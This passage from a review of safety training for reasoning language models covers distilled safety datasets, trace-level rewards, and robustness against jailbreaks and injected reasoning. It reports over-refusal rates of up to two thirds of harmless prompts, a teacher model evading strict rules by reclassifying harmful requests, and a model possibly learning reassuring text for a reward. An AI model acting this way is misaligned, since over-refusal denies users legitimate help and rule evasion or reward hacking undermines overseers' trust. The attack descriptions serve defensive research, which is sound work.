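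SafeChain keeps a prompt only if all five of the teacher's answers are safe, which favours easy prompts. A prompt that the teacher answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of being kept (0.9⁵), while one it answers safely half the time has a 3% chance. The dataset therefore contains few of the prompts that a student most needs help with.

Training on SafeChain modestly raised the 7-billion-parameter student's safety scores, from 36.4% to 53.4% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 61.2% on WildJailbreak. Jiang and colleagues also trained the student on the same instructions with safe responses from GPT-3.5, which doesn't produce reasoning traces. The student's safety scores rose much further, to 95.2% and 96.8%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. After training on SafeChain, it scored 39.6% on that test. On this evidence, training on plain answers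 improved safety more, but training on traces preserved the model's ability to program.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, were much more selective. They gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy, self-harm and misinformation. For each category the researchers wrote a policy with an objective and rules for responding, based on the published policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 each instruction with the relevant policy, and it wrote a reasoning trace and an answer.

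GPT-4o scored each result out of 10 for safety, for using only the relevant rules, and for sound reasoning that agreed with the answer. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing examples from the most over-represented sources and categories.

They fine-tuned five students of DeepSeek-R1 on the 1,000 examples, which took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors for the 8-billion-parameter model. Across the five students, the average safety score over four tests rose by 40.0 percentage points. The smallest student's score rose from 35.8% to 90.3%, and that of the largest, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 68.4% to 96.1%. Average scores on reasoning tests fell by 1.1 points.

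Comparisons with other training sets help explain the gain. The two smallest students averaged 25.2 points lower when trained on 1,000 random SafeChain examples instead of STAR-1. That comparison is a little unfair because fewer than half of the SafeChain examples have harmful prompts, but STAR-1 also beat the full SafeChain set, which has nearly 18,000 harmful prompts, by 20.9 points. A set of 1,000 lower-scoring examples made in the same way as STAR-1 fell 11.9 points short of it, so strict filtering seems to matter too.

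In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues deleted the traces from STAR-1 and trained on the answers alone. Safety fell by 36.2 points for the student with 1.5 billion parameters, 14.1 for the one with 7 billion and 5.1 for the one with 8 billion. This is the most direct evidence for teaching reasoning, because the prompts and answers stayed the same. The smaller drops for larger students suggest that they may need the traces less, though the 8-billion-parameter model also comes from a different family. For ordinary chat models, training without the traces worked slightly better.

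In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, but they tried detailed policies and then dropped them. When given the policies, the teacher sometimes reasoned its way around the stricter rules by assigning a harmful request to a more permissive category. This complicates the case for teaching with written rules, since a model that can reason about rules can also reason about exceptions. They switched to plainly unacceptable prompts and one general instruction to look for risks and clearly refuse if it found any. They then removed every response without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 direct requests and 5,000 jailbreaks.

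The trained models refused far more often. On StrongREJECT, which scores harm from 0 to 1, the 32-billion-parameter student's score fell from 0.25 to 0.00. Its score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request in response to the student's replies. The average over five tests of reasoning and truthfulness rose slightly, from 69.65 to 70.32.

Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025) built *UnsafeChain* to supply the hard prompts that the other filters remove. They gave prompts to an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and looked for responses that Llama-Guard judged unsafe. GPT-4.1 rewrote these as safe reasoning and a safe answer, and Llama-Guard checked the new version. The set has 13,604 examples, including 10,000 from WildJailbreak and a few thousand on mathematics, programming and factual questions. Not all of the prompts are hard, since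 only 126 of the 213 from StrongREJECT had drawn an unsafe response.

The rewritten response replaces the unsafe one, so the student learns a good response to a difficult prompt. Tomar and colleagues describe this as teaching models to recover from unsafe outputs, but the student isn't trained on examples of bad reasoning followed by a correction.

Their gains were uneven. The 7-billion-parameter student's safety score rose from 32.0% to 58.0% on StrongREJECT and from 60.8% to 74.8% on WildJailbreak, but its training had included prompts from both benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, which supplied no training prompts, its score rose only from 52.0% to 52.3%. The 8-billion-parameter student gained 6.7 points on JailbreakBench, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness fell from 37.4% to 9.8%. Tomar and colleagues attribute the lower scores on this kind of test largely to how they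 extracted answers.

They also failed to reproduce part of the SafeChain result. In their tests, SafeChain lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's StrongREJECT score from 31.9% to 26.5%. STAR-1 left the score almost unchanged, at 31.0%, although Wang and colleagues had measured 99.0% for the same student.

The training set-up probably explains much of this. Wang and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights over five passes through the data, while Tomar and colleagues made two passes and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Tomar and colleagues also used a limit of 1,024 tokens, compared with 8,192 in the SafeChain study. Such light training on only 1,000 examples may hardly change a model. Tomar and colleagues' finding that 1,000 hard cases from UnsafeChain beat STAR-1 in 21 of 36 comparisons is therefore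 weak evidence about which data is better.

### Which flaws in the traces matter

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found that traces written by DeepSeek-R1 can be poor training data even after a classifier removes the unsafe ones. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, had DeepSeek-R1 respond, and kept 1,000 responses that passed ReasoningShield, a classifier that checks both trace and answer. After training on these, the 7-billion-parameter student still gave harmful answers to 54% of requests under the rewriting attack, compared with 66% before.

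The researchers then used OpenAI's o3 to look for five flaws in the traces:

- The trace never recognises that the request is harmful.
- It recognises the harm but wavers over whether to help anyway, which they call strong vacillation.
- It rejects the harmful core of the request but wavers over harmless-looking parts of the framing, such as a persona the user wants it to adopt. They call this weak vacillation.
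- It adds harmful details while explaining the danger.
- It decides to refuse, but the answer complies.

Filtering with ReasoningShield made most of these flaws rarer, but the share of traces with weak vacillation doubled, from 33% to 66%. This makes sense, because such traces contain nothing harmful for a classifier to catch. To test whether weak vacillation mattered, the researchers trained the student on sets of 250 examples. Removing every other flaw brought no improvement. When they removed weak vacillation as well, attack success fell from 45% to 21%.

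A student model that imitates these traces seems to learn that it can comply with part of a jailbreak. Discarding every flawed trace would leave only 6.6% of the data, so Zhang, Loye and colleagues instead changed the instruction to the teacher. They first used RealSafe-R1's instruction, then wrote a stricter version that required an immediate refusal, ruled out any search for alternative ways to comply, and required the answer to follow the decision in the trace.

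They also tested how much reasoning a student needs. In some training sets, GPT-4o wrote a short trace or went through a fixed checklist of harm categories. In one set, the trace was empty and the answer was a stock refusal. The table averages the results over four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Attack success covers plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak. Lower is better in both columns.

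| Training data | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 58.8 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces, filtered | 40.8 | 1.9 |
| Traces written under the RealSafe-R1 instruction | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Traces written under the stricter instruction | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Short traces | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Checklist traces | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Empty traces with a stock refusal | 31.5 | 4.8 |

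On tests like these, a short trace or a checklist did about as well as the best long traces, so long deliberation over the rules evidently isn't necessary. This weakens the argument that models become safer by thinking hard about policy. Some reasoning did help, though. With empty traces, the results ranged from 1.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B to 63.3% for the 7-billion-parameter student, which was that student's starting figure. Qwen3-14B's low figure came with a drop in its LiveCodeBench score from 63.9% to 25.9%.

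The small differences in the table deserve little weight because each attack used only 50 questions, so one answer moves a result by two percentage points. The figures probably make over-refusal look rarer than it is, because every training set included 100 harmless prompts from XSTest and the researchers measured over-refusal on the other 150.

The stricter instruction also gives the student no examples of recovery, where reasoning starts towards compliance and then turns back. In the traces it produces, the model identifies the harm, refuses and stops. The data that does best on ordinary safety tests may therefore prepare students poorly for reasoning that is already going wrong. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested students with injected reasoning, and those trained on three of the four public datasets were indeed highly vulnerable.

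### The cost in over-refusal

The same study by Zhu and colleagues has the best side-by-side comparison of the datasets' downsides. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 after training on each dataset. They used Llama-Guard to judge the answers to harmful prompts and searched for refusal phrases to count refusals of harmless ones. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

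| Training data | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, WildJailbreak jailbreaks | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 26.0 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| SafeChain | 38.0 | 24.0 | 28.8 | 14.7 |
| UnsafeChain | 27.0 | 19.3 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| STAR-1 | 6.0 | 17.3 | 42.0 | 33.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 66.4 | 60.6 |

Before training, the student refused 42 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. It refused 72 after training on SafeChain, 105 after STAR-1 and 166 after RealSafe-R1. The RealSafe-R1 model, which was the safest on harmful prompts, therefore refused about two thirds of the harmless ones. XSTest prompts are designed to resemble harmful requests, so a model would refuse a much smaller share of everyday questions. But people do ask how to kill a computer process, and a model that refuses to answer has learned to react to the wording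 instead of applying the rule.

Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 examples each from SafeChain, UnsafeChain and STAR-1, but the released RealSafe-R1 model had trained on 15,000. Some of RealSafe-R1's extra safety and extra refusals may come from its larger training set.

The mix of prompts is probably more important. Every example in RealSafe-R1 ends in a refusal, and all the prompts in STAR-1 are harmful, whereas more than half of those in SafeChain are harmless. A student trained only on refusals can lower its loss by refusing every prompt, and nothing in the data penalises this.

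Two other results support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, two students properly answered 78.1% of XSTest prompts, up from 68.9%, but their average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues used the RealSafe-R1 instruction with 100 harmless prompts mixed in, the 7-billion-parameter student refused only 5.3% of the safe test prompts.

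Model size also matters. In their own tests, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found that RealSafe-R1 raised full refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 8.4% to 88.8% for the 7-billion-parameter student, but only from 4.8% to 18.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one. They call the change a "slight increase", which is not an accurate description of the smaller model's result. Developers working with large models may face a milder trade-off than the one shown in these tables. However, the larger model also refused fewer of the unsafe prompts, 81.0% compared with 98.0% for the smaller one.

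### Do safer teachers make safer students?

A student model that imitates reasoning ought to benefit from a teacher that reasons more safely. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this in April 2026 on all 42 pairings of seven teachers and six students. The teachers were reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, mostly from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The students began as non-reasoning chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each teacher was given the relevant policies and responded to the 41,000 prompts used to build STAR-1. Llama-Guard removed the unsafe responses, and the students trained on the rest without the policies.

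Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. Some capable teachers worked poorly with particular students, even when both came from the same original model, and later reinforcement learning did not close the gap. Small teachers had a clearer drawback, because the best student of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher lost 48–57% of its general ability, as measured by tests of mathematics and knowledge.

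The students had learned to reason about safety but didn't do so dependably. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, more than half of the eight were safe for many prompts where a single response had been unsafe.

To find out where the unsafe responses came from, the researchers compared each trained student with the chat model it had been before this training. They had both models read the same response and calculated the average divergence between their predictions,

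D = (1/L) × Σ KL( P(· | t₁, …, tₗ₋₁) ‖ P_start(· | t₁, …, tₗ₋₁) ),

where L is the length of the prompt and response, the sum runs over every position l, P is the trained student and P_start the original chat model. Unsafe responses tended to have a lower D. In other words, the trained student predicted them much as the original model would have.

A second measure separated safe from unsafe responses more clearly. As a model reads text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, or vector. Let h be the trained student's vector for the last token of the response and h₀ the original model's. Their similarity is

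sim = (h · h₀) / (|h| × |h₀|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Unsafe responses had higher values. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that these responses are left over from the original model, in places where the new training hasn't changed it enough.

This is plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits the measurements. The original models did not write safety traces, so a response with little safety reasoning will look more like their usual output, regardless of where its harmful content came from. The similarity might therefore mean that the student skipped the new procedure. Either way, fine-tuning on good traces has added a new behavior without fully replacing the old one.

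The researchers turned this into a method for choosing answers. The student writes eight responses, and the system returns the one with the lowest similarity to the original model. The method used the twelfth layer throughout and cut attack success by 28.2% on DAN (a set of jailbreak prompts), 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT. These are relative reductions, so a 20% attack success rate on StrongREJECT would fall to about 13%. After reinforcement learning, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. Picking a response at random made little difference after fine-tuning. Picking the response in which the student was most confident was much worse, raising attack success on StrongREJECT by 87.2%.

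The method still misses many of the safe responses available to it. If each response to a prompt had an independent 40% chance of being unsafe, all eight would be unsafe only 0.07% of the time, so a perfect selector would almost always have a safe one to choose. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to generate eight responses and run a second model over each. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge showed relative drops of 7.6% and 11.4%, more than the "minimal" loss the researchers describe. Because Llama-Guard filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the results, the student models may have learned its errors along with its standards.

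Even so, the basic training helped against an adaptive attack, which revises its request after each reply. For a student with 7 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 18% of the time after training on the traces, compared with 68% for the original chat model. For a student with 1 billion parameters, the success rate fell from 88% to 68%. Choosing among eight responses gave almost no further benefit in this test.

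### The safest models do reason

The student models in these studies are small, and most learned from a family of models with weak safety training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026) compares a wider range of 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five safety benchmarks. A response counted as safe only if both the trace and the answer were safe, and the judge model voted nine times on each. The ranking uses each model's worst result on each benchmark across several conditions, some of them adversarial.

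The three safest models were reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Li and colleagues credit these models' ability to reflect, which may help a model move from an unsafe line of thought to a neutral one and then to a safe one. If that is right, reasoning can give a model some ability to recover even without special training to do so.

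The rest of the ranking makes reasoning look less decisive. Seed-OSS and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 all reason before they answer, yet they were among the three most vulnerable families. The distilled models also did consistently worse than their base models. Gemma-3-27B-IT, a chat model without a reasoning mode, ranked in the top five. Size doesn't explain the order either, since the smaller GPT-OSS model ranked above the larger one.

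Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps between model families reflect how much each developer invested in safety and how mature its training process was. That would reconcile their ranking with the poor results of the teacher-student experiments, because a developer that trains its own reasoning model can build safety into every stage, while an academic team usually has a finished student model and a few thousand traces. Two of the top three models come from OpenAI, which developed deliberative alignment, so training on written rules may have helped. But Li and colleagues compared finished models, so their ranking can't separate the effect of written rules from the rest of OpenAI's training.

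## The case for rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can refuse a harmful request for a bad reason, such as an alarming word or a superficial resemblance to requests it refused in training. If training rewards only the answer, this refusal gets the same reward as one based on understanding the request. The model may still help with a harmful request that avoids the alarming words and refuse a harmless one that contains them. Some researchers therefore want training to favour sound safety judgements in the reasoning trace as well as safe answers. Fine-tuning on worked examples shows a model such judgements but doesn't score the ones it writes itself.

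*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that the problem is real. It uses Beyond Safe Answers (BSA), a benchmark of 2,000 prompts that scores the reasoning separately from the answer. One comparison model, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, was trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO) with a single safety judgment of each response. Its answers were safe 98.25% of the time, but its reasoning passed only 12.25% of the time, an unusual drop from 38.38% before training. GRPO with the same kind of reward raised the reasoning score slightly, to 40.88%, but most of the reasoning still failed even though 99.88% of the answers were safe.

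### RAPO: more judgements for more complicated requests

Risk-Aware Preference Optimization (*RAPO*; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theory of how much safety reasoning a request needs. It models a reasoning trace as a series of pairs, each with a concept and a safety judgement about it. For example, a sentence that identifies a weapon in the request and calls it harmful is one pair. Sentences that only work on the task contain no safety judgement.

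In the theory, a disguised request mixes one harmful concept, c₀, with k harmless ones, such as a fictional setting. Each concept is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, and the request is their average. The model gives every input a refusal score and refuses if the score reaches δ, a number between 0 and 1. The harmful concept alone scores δ and the harmless concepts score 0, so the disguised request scores only δ/(k + 1), which is too low for the model to refuse.

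Judgements in the trace can raise the score. Wei and colleagues borrow an earlier result, that a simplified version of a model's attention mechanism can treat statements in its context as training examples and take a step of gradient descent on them. If the trace contains t correct judgements about c₀, and η is the size of the step, the score becomes

[δ + tη(1 − δ)] / (k + 1).

This reaches δ when t ≥ kδ / (η(1 − δ)), so the number of judgements has to grow in proportion to k.

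Suppose δ and η are both 0.5. The model refuses the undisguised request at once, because that request scores 0.5. With three harmless concepts around it, the request scores 0.125. Each judgement adds 0.0625, so a single sentence of caution leaves the score at 0.1875 and the model complies. It needs six judgements to refuse, and with seven harmless concepts it would need 14.

The proof assumes that every judgement correctly identifies the harmful concept, so it gives the number of times a model must state its finding but not how the model arrives at it. The sixth repetition also counts for as much as the first, unlike in careful reasoning. By the same formula, an injected statement that the harmful concept is acceptable would lower the score by ηδ/(k + 1), which is also 0.0625 in the example, so it would cancel one correct judgement. Wei and colleagues don't pursue this consequence.

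For evidence, they gave Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B jailbreaks at three levels of complexity. From the lowest level to the highest, attack success rose from 9% to 58% and the average trace grew from 371 tokens to 1,096. Safety reasoning fell from 55.1% to 24.8% of the trace when the model refused, and from 27.2% to 6.4% when it gave a harmful answer. This fits the theory, but the measure is crude because it counts any sentence containing a string such as "harm", "illegal" or "cannot" as safety reasoning. A trace that ends in a refusal will tend to contain those words whatever caused the refusal.

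RAPO training has two stages. Fine-tuning first teaches the model to open every trace with a paragraph of safety analysis, which is longer for more complex requests. GRPO then maximises the sum of two rewards, with the original model acting as judge:

- The trace reward is 1 if the opening paragraph suits the complexity of the request, 0 if it is too short or too long, and −1 if it contains anything other than safety analysis.
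- The answer reward is 1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

A refusal of a harmful request earns a reward of 2 if the paragraph of reasoning before it is adequate and 1 if that paragraph is hasty. A reward based only on the outcome would be the same for both.

The table gives, as percentages, attack success on WildJailbreak (lower is better) and the share of safe XSTest prompts that the models answered (higher is better). The judge of attack success read both the trace and the answer.

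| Model | Attack success, untrained | Attack success, answer reward only | Attack success, RAPO | XSTest answered, untrained | XSTest answered, RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3 | 38.5 | 7.4 | 99.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9 | 31.4 | 15.8 | 97.6 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 1.5B | 68.7 | 42.5 | 5.6 | 96.0 | 93.6 |

These figures make the trace reward look more effective than it is, because the answer-only models apparently skipped the first stage of training. Wei and colleagues made a fairer comparison on Qwen3-1.7B by removing parts of the method one at a time. The first stage alone reduced attack success to 36.1%. Adding only the trace reward reduced it to 34.4%, adding only the answer reward to 22.3%, and adding both to 15.8%. The trace reward lowered attack success by 6.5 points when combined with the answer reward, but by only 1.7 points without it.

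Wei and colleagues tested RAPO on direct and disguised requests, including attacks that keep rewriting the request. Those attacks succeeded 14–19% of the time. They did not test RAPO with injected reasoning, which it could be especially vulnerable to. The safety analysis comes first in the trace, so an adversary who writes the opening can replace it, and the training does not teach the model to add the analysis later.

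### Alignment-Weighted DPO and the disabled attention heads

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) first asked whether refusals depend on reasoning at all. They studied ordinary chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, training probes (simple classifiers) on the output of each attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another. For each head, they trained a safety probe to tell harmful questions from ordinary factual ones, and a reasoning probe to tell right answers to common-sense questions from wrong ones. The safety probes were almost always right, even in the earliest layers. The reasoning probes' accuracy stayed near chance (50%) for the first 11 layers and rose above 60% only after that.

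The researchers then disabled the 10% of heads in those 11 layers whose reasoning probes had done best. Accuracy on the reasoning task fell to about 50% in the later layers as well, while the safety probes stayed near 100%. They also had three of the models answer the questions, with these results in percentages:

| Model | Common-sense accuracy, before | Common-sense accuracy, after | Safe responses, before | Safe responses, after |
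|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4 | 23.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.7 | 33.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3 | 32.8 | 97.0 | 98.2 |

The fall to chance refers to the probes. The common-sense questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%, and only the 7-billion-parameter model came close to that.

The experiment shows that these chat models can refuse plainly harmful questions even when the heads they need for common-sense questions are disabled. Hu and colleagues go further than the evidence supports when they conclude that the models don't understand why a request is harmful and that this leaves them open to jailbreaks. The harmful questions were undisguised, and vocabulary alone may be enough to recognise them, so the result is weak evidence about requests whose harm is less obvious. The models also wrote no reasoning traces, so the experiment can't show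 whether a reasoning model's refusal depends on its trace. A damaged model may even look safe because its replies are too garbled to be useful. Disabling the same number of heads at random would have been a useful control.

To make refusals depend on reasoning, Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned base models on 20,000 examples with written reasoning, 4,000 of them about safety. This step produced most of the improvement. For Llama 3.1 8B, average attack success across plain requests and 20 kinds of disguised requests fell from 39.0% to 5.4%. In about 15% of the remaining failures, only the trace or only the answer was harmful.

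Ordinary preference tuning treats the output as a whole, so Hu and colleagues split it. The fine-tuned model writes five responses to each jailbreak prompt, and GPT-4o scores the harm in each trace, each answer and each full response from 0 to 1. Two responses form a pair if their full scores differ by more than 0.5. Let dᵣ be the difference in harm between their traces, and dₐ the difference between their answers. The loss is

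loss = [dᵣ / (dᵣ + dₐ)] × Lᵣ + [dₐ / (dᵣ + dₐ)] × Lₐ,

where Lᵣ and Lₐ are the usual preference loss calculated on the trace alone and on the answer alone. If the traces score 0.3 and 0.1 and the answers 0.9 and 0.1, the trace gets a weight of 0.2 and the answer 0.8, so training concentrates on the part that went wrong.

With the same data and Llama 3.1 8B, average attack success was 1.83% after standard preference tuning and 0.81% after the weighted version. Nearly all of the difference came from encoded requests, where the rate was 4.32% with the standard loss and 0.11% with the weighted one. The gap was under 0.4 percentage points for every other group of attacks.

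These tests used disguised requests, plus one attack that prompts the model to skip its reasoning. Under that attack, the average attack success rate against Llama 3.2 3B was 0.76%, compared with 0.58% normally. This differs from injected reasoning because the trace is missing instead of unsafe. The result also raises a problem for the theory behind the method, because if the model really did skip its trace and still refused almost as reliably, the written reasoning wasn't what made it refuse.

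### Training a model to judge its own answers

In May 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried a less direct way to teach safety judgement in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*. They found that models trained to answer safely were often poor at recognising unsafe answers. They measured this by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The F1 of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 71.1 to 53.9 after safety fine-tuning on STAR-1, below the 60.4 expected from guessing.

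The SInternal method trains a model to critique its own answers, without ever showing it an example of a good refusal. The model writes eight answers to each training prompt, and the researchers keep a harmful prompt only if some of the answers are safe and others unsafe. Claude 4 Sonnet then criticises one answer of each kind against a list of safety rules and gives a verdict. Fine-tuning on about 6,000 of these critiques teaches the model to write the critique and verdict itself when given the rules, the prompt and the answer.

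The student's F1 score rose to 89.3. Claude also supplied the reference verdicts for this test, so the score partly measures agreement with the teacher. More surprisingly, the student's own answers became safer. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 44.4% to 6.8%, compared with 18.4% after STAR-1, and the student answered slightly more of XSTest's safe prompts than before. The critiques mattered much more than the verdicts. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 22.4% without the critiques and 7.6% without the verdicts. The share of reasoning traces in which the student checked the safety of its own response under attack also rose, from 16.0% to 50.4%.

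Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested HCoT, an attack that misleads a model with reasoning that favours compliance. It succeeded every time against the three untrained students and 90–94% of the time after SInternal. Adding GRPO with a reward on the answer after SInternal lowered the rate to 38–64%, whereas GRPO alone left it at 94–96%. Learning to judge answers evidently gave reinforcement learning a better starting point, though the attack still often worked. HCoT's creators designed it for commercial models such as o1, whose ordinary users control only the request, so these figures probably don't cover reasoning injected into the trace. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that how to check during the reasoning, rather than after the answer, is an open problem.

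### Removing the shortcuts

Another approach is to make shortcuts useless, without scoring the judgements in the trace. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) identifies two kinds of shortcut. Models tie refusal to sensitive words and to the chat template, the standard markers that developers put around a user's message. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 responded safely to 99.0% of StrongREJECT requests with the template and 77.7% without it.

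The researchers followed one reinforcement learning run as these habits formed. For the first 40 steps, safety depended increasingly on the template. From step 40 to step 100, that dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising, which suggests the model had switched to relying on sensitive words. After that, nearly every output earned full reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

DeShortcut-Align first masks each word of a harmful request in turn and measures how much the log-probability of the refusal changes while the trace stays fixed. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests that use the most influential words, which are added to the training data with helpful answers. An additional loss trains the model to produce the same safe output when it can't attend to the template's markers. During reinforcement learning, this loss applies only to outputs that a judge has approved. The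 reward depends on refusal or helpfulness and on the output's format and coherence.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method cut the 7-billion-parameter student's average over-refusal on three tests from 74.3% to 31.0%. It also reduced the average loss of safety without the template from 6.5 points to 3.6. Safety under normal conditions fell slightly, from 99.9% to 97.1%. The 74.3% over-refusal rate suggests that the original model achieved its near-perfect safety score in large part by refusing anything that looked dangerous.

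Liu and colleagues tested the method with the template removed and with disguised requests, but not with injected reasoning. One of their attacks is slightly closer to injection because it alters the request to try to make the model begin a harmful reply where its reasoning should start. The model withstood 95% of these attempts, compared with 84% after ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the attacker still controls only the request, and when an attempt failed, the model may never have begun the harmful reply.

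### Four rewards instead of one

SAVeR², from November 2026, scores the reasoning most directly. For each harmful prompt, GPT-4o gives four rewards between 0 and 1, which training adds together:

- whether the trace explicitly assesses the risk
- whether the trace and answer are both free of harmful content
- whether the safety analysis in the trace agrees with the answer
- whether the answer offers constructive advice besides refusing.

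A second model writes grading guidelines for each prompt. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones have similar rewards, for recognising that the request is safe and for answering it.

The training step is a version of GRPO that tries to protect the model's general reasoning. Let gₛ be the gradient of the safety loss and gᵣ the gradient of the loss on mathematics, programming and similar tasks. If their inner product is negative, improving safety would make the other tasks worse, so the algorithm removes the conflicting part:

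g̃ₛ = gₛ − [min(0, gₛ · gᵣ) / |gᵣ|²] × gᵣ.

For example, if gᵣ = (1, 0) and gₛ = (−1, 2), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). The correction prevents a conflict only to a first approximation, for very small steps. In practice, the 7-billion-parameter student's average score on general tests fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8.

That student's reasoning score on BSA rose from 24.6% to 77.9%, while ordinary GRPO reached 27.3%. The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. But with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method scored 30.6% and barely beat several simpler methods. Removing the reward for assessing risk lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's safety score on WildJailbreak from 98.4% to 89.6%. The other three rewards stayed in place, so this drop supports rewarding the trace.

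The safety scores in the main comparison match those of a version that refused 47.7% of harmless look-alike requests, compared with 4.7% for the original student. Training with harmless prompts cut that version's refusal rate to 22.3% but also lowered the WildJailbreak score to 95.6%. Sun and colleagues ran their main safety tests on direct and disguised requests, so these results don't cover injected reasoning.

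### Could the reward just teach reassuring text?

A judge scores a reasoning trace from its text alone, which doesn't show whether the reasoning influenced the answer. A model could keep refusing because of a keyword while learning to write a convincing safety analysis to justify the refusal. This would raise its score without making its refusals more reliable.

RAPO's reward looks vulnerable to this because the judge's instructions define adequate analysis largely by length: 2–4 sentences for a simple request, 5–8 for an indirect one and more than 8 for a complex one. Wei and colleagues anticipated that a model might write ever longer analyses to earn a higher reward, so they give no reward for excessively long ones. This discourages excessive length, but a model can still pad its analysis to the expected number of sentences. The small effect of the trace reward on its own also suggests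 that learning to write a suitable paragraph does little to make the answer safe.

Sun and colleagues argue that a single coarse reward encourages reward hacking, so they use four. The reward for agreement catches a model that writes a cautious trace and then gives a harmful answer, but it wouldn't catch one that refuses by reflex and makes up the analysis, because that output would score well on all four rewards.

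Traces are also harder to grade than answers. When Hu and colleagues reworded their grading instructions to GPT-4o, the scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.91 for answers but only 0.58 for traces. Hu and colleagues consider this adequate consistency, but it is a weakness for training because some of the reward then depends on how the developers phrased their instructions. SInternal and DeShortcut-Align largely avoid the problem because their reinforcement learning stages don't score the safety judgements in the trace.

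If training succeeds in tying the answer to the trace, an adversary who controls the trace could also control the answer. SAVeR² rewards a model for answers that agree with its own safety analysis, and during training the model writes that analysis itself. If injected reasoning declares a harmful request acceptable, the safe response is to disagree with the trace, and a model trained for agreement may be less likely to do so.

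## What safety-trained models do when their reasoning has already gone wrong

After reinforcement learning with DAPO, a 14-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 answered 99.04% of StrongREJECT's harmful prompts safely. When Peng and colleagues made it continue from another model's unsafe reasoning, it answered 80.51% safely, and the number of harmful answers rose from about 3 to 61 out of 313. Versions of the same student fine-tuned on safe reasoning traces scored lower in both conditions. Continuing from unsafe reasoning reduced the safety score from 82.74% to 59.11% for the version trained on STAR-1, and from 69.65% to 54.95% for the one trained on SafeChain.

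### Safety scores under injected reasoning

Peng and colleagues took the injected text from the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the least safe of those they tested, and had GPT-4o judge the final answers. The table gives safety scores as percentages, averaged over three runs. The models in the last two rows were trained on the same 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 for reducing over-refusal and 3,000 mathematics problems.

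| Training | 8B, ordinary | 8B, injected | 14B, ordinary | 14B, injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.83 | 45.05 | 68.69 | 49.20 |
| SafeChain | 68.05 | 60.38 | 69.65 | 54.95 |
| STAR-1 | 77.00 | 59.42 | 82.74 | 59.11 |
| Fine-tuning, mixed prompts | 73.48 | 57.51 | 85.43 | 59.11 |
| DAPO, mixed prompts | 96.81 | 79.23 | 99.04 | 80.51 |

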